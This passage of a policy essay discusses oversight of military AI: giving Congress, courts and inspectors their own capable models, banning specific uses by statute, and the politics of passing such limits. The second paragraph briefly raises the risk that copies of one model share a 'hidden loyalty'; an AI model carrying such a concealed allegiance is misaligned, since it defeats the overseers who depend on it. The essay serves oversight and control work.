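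Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing powerful AI among several independent bodies, so that no small group has it alone. Congress, the courts and the inspectors could each have models as good as the Pentagon's. Another reason, from O'Keefe and colleagues, is that people may eventually need help from AI they trust to judge what very capable systems are doing.

For shared access to work, each branch would need its own servers and staff, because Congress would need the Pentagon's permission to use a model on Pentagon machines. At least one of the models should come from a different developer, since copies of the same model could share a hidden loyalty. The branches would also need the same secret data, because even a very capable model that saw only the Pentagon's briefing slides would find little of what the briefers wanted to hide. However, every extra copy would give foreign spies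 another place to steal the weights from, so shared access would make the programme somewhat less secure.

A statute could forbid particular uses of AI even if the contract and the model allowed them. The fiscal 2025 defence policy act is a weak precedent because it states a policy without setting a penalty. It declares that AI should not undermine the requirement for a human to take positive action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A ban on spending money on particular uses would be firmer, because officials who knowingly break such a ban commit a crime, although almost no one has been convicted.

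Such a ban would have to cover secret programmes and describe the forbidden act precisely. "No system may fire on people inside the United States unless a named officer has approved that attack" would be harder to evade than "No fully autonomous weapons", which would invite the arguments over definitions that already surround the OpenAI contract. The ban would also depend on the logs and inspectors, because someone outside the programme must be able to discover a violation.

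Democrats cannot pass such a law alone after January. They will be four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. They can more easily refuse to fund a programme, because the president cannot create an appropriation with a veto, but that would not affect money Congress has already granted.

MINT Lab asks why any institution would voluntarily close a responsibility gap that serves its interests. A president is unlikely to ask for limits on his own systems, and his opponents may lose interest in limits once they hold the office. The best time to agree on limits is before either party knows who will next command the systems, which for the presidency means before the November 2028 election.
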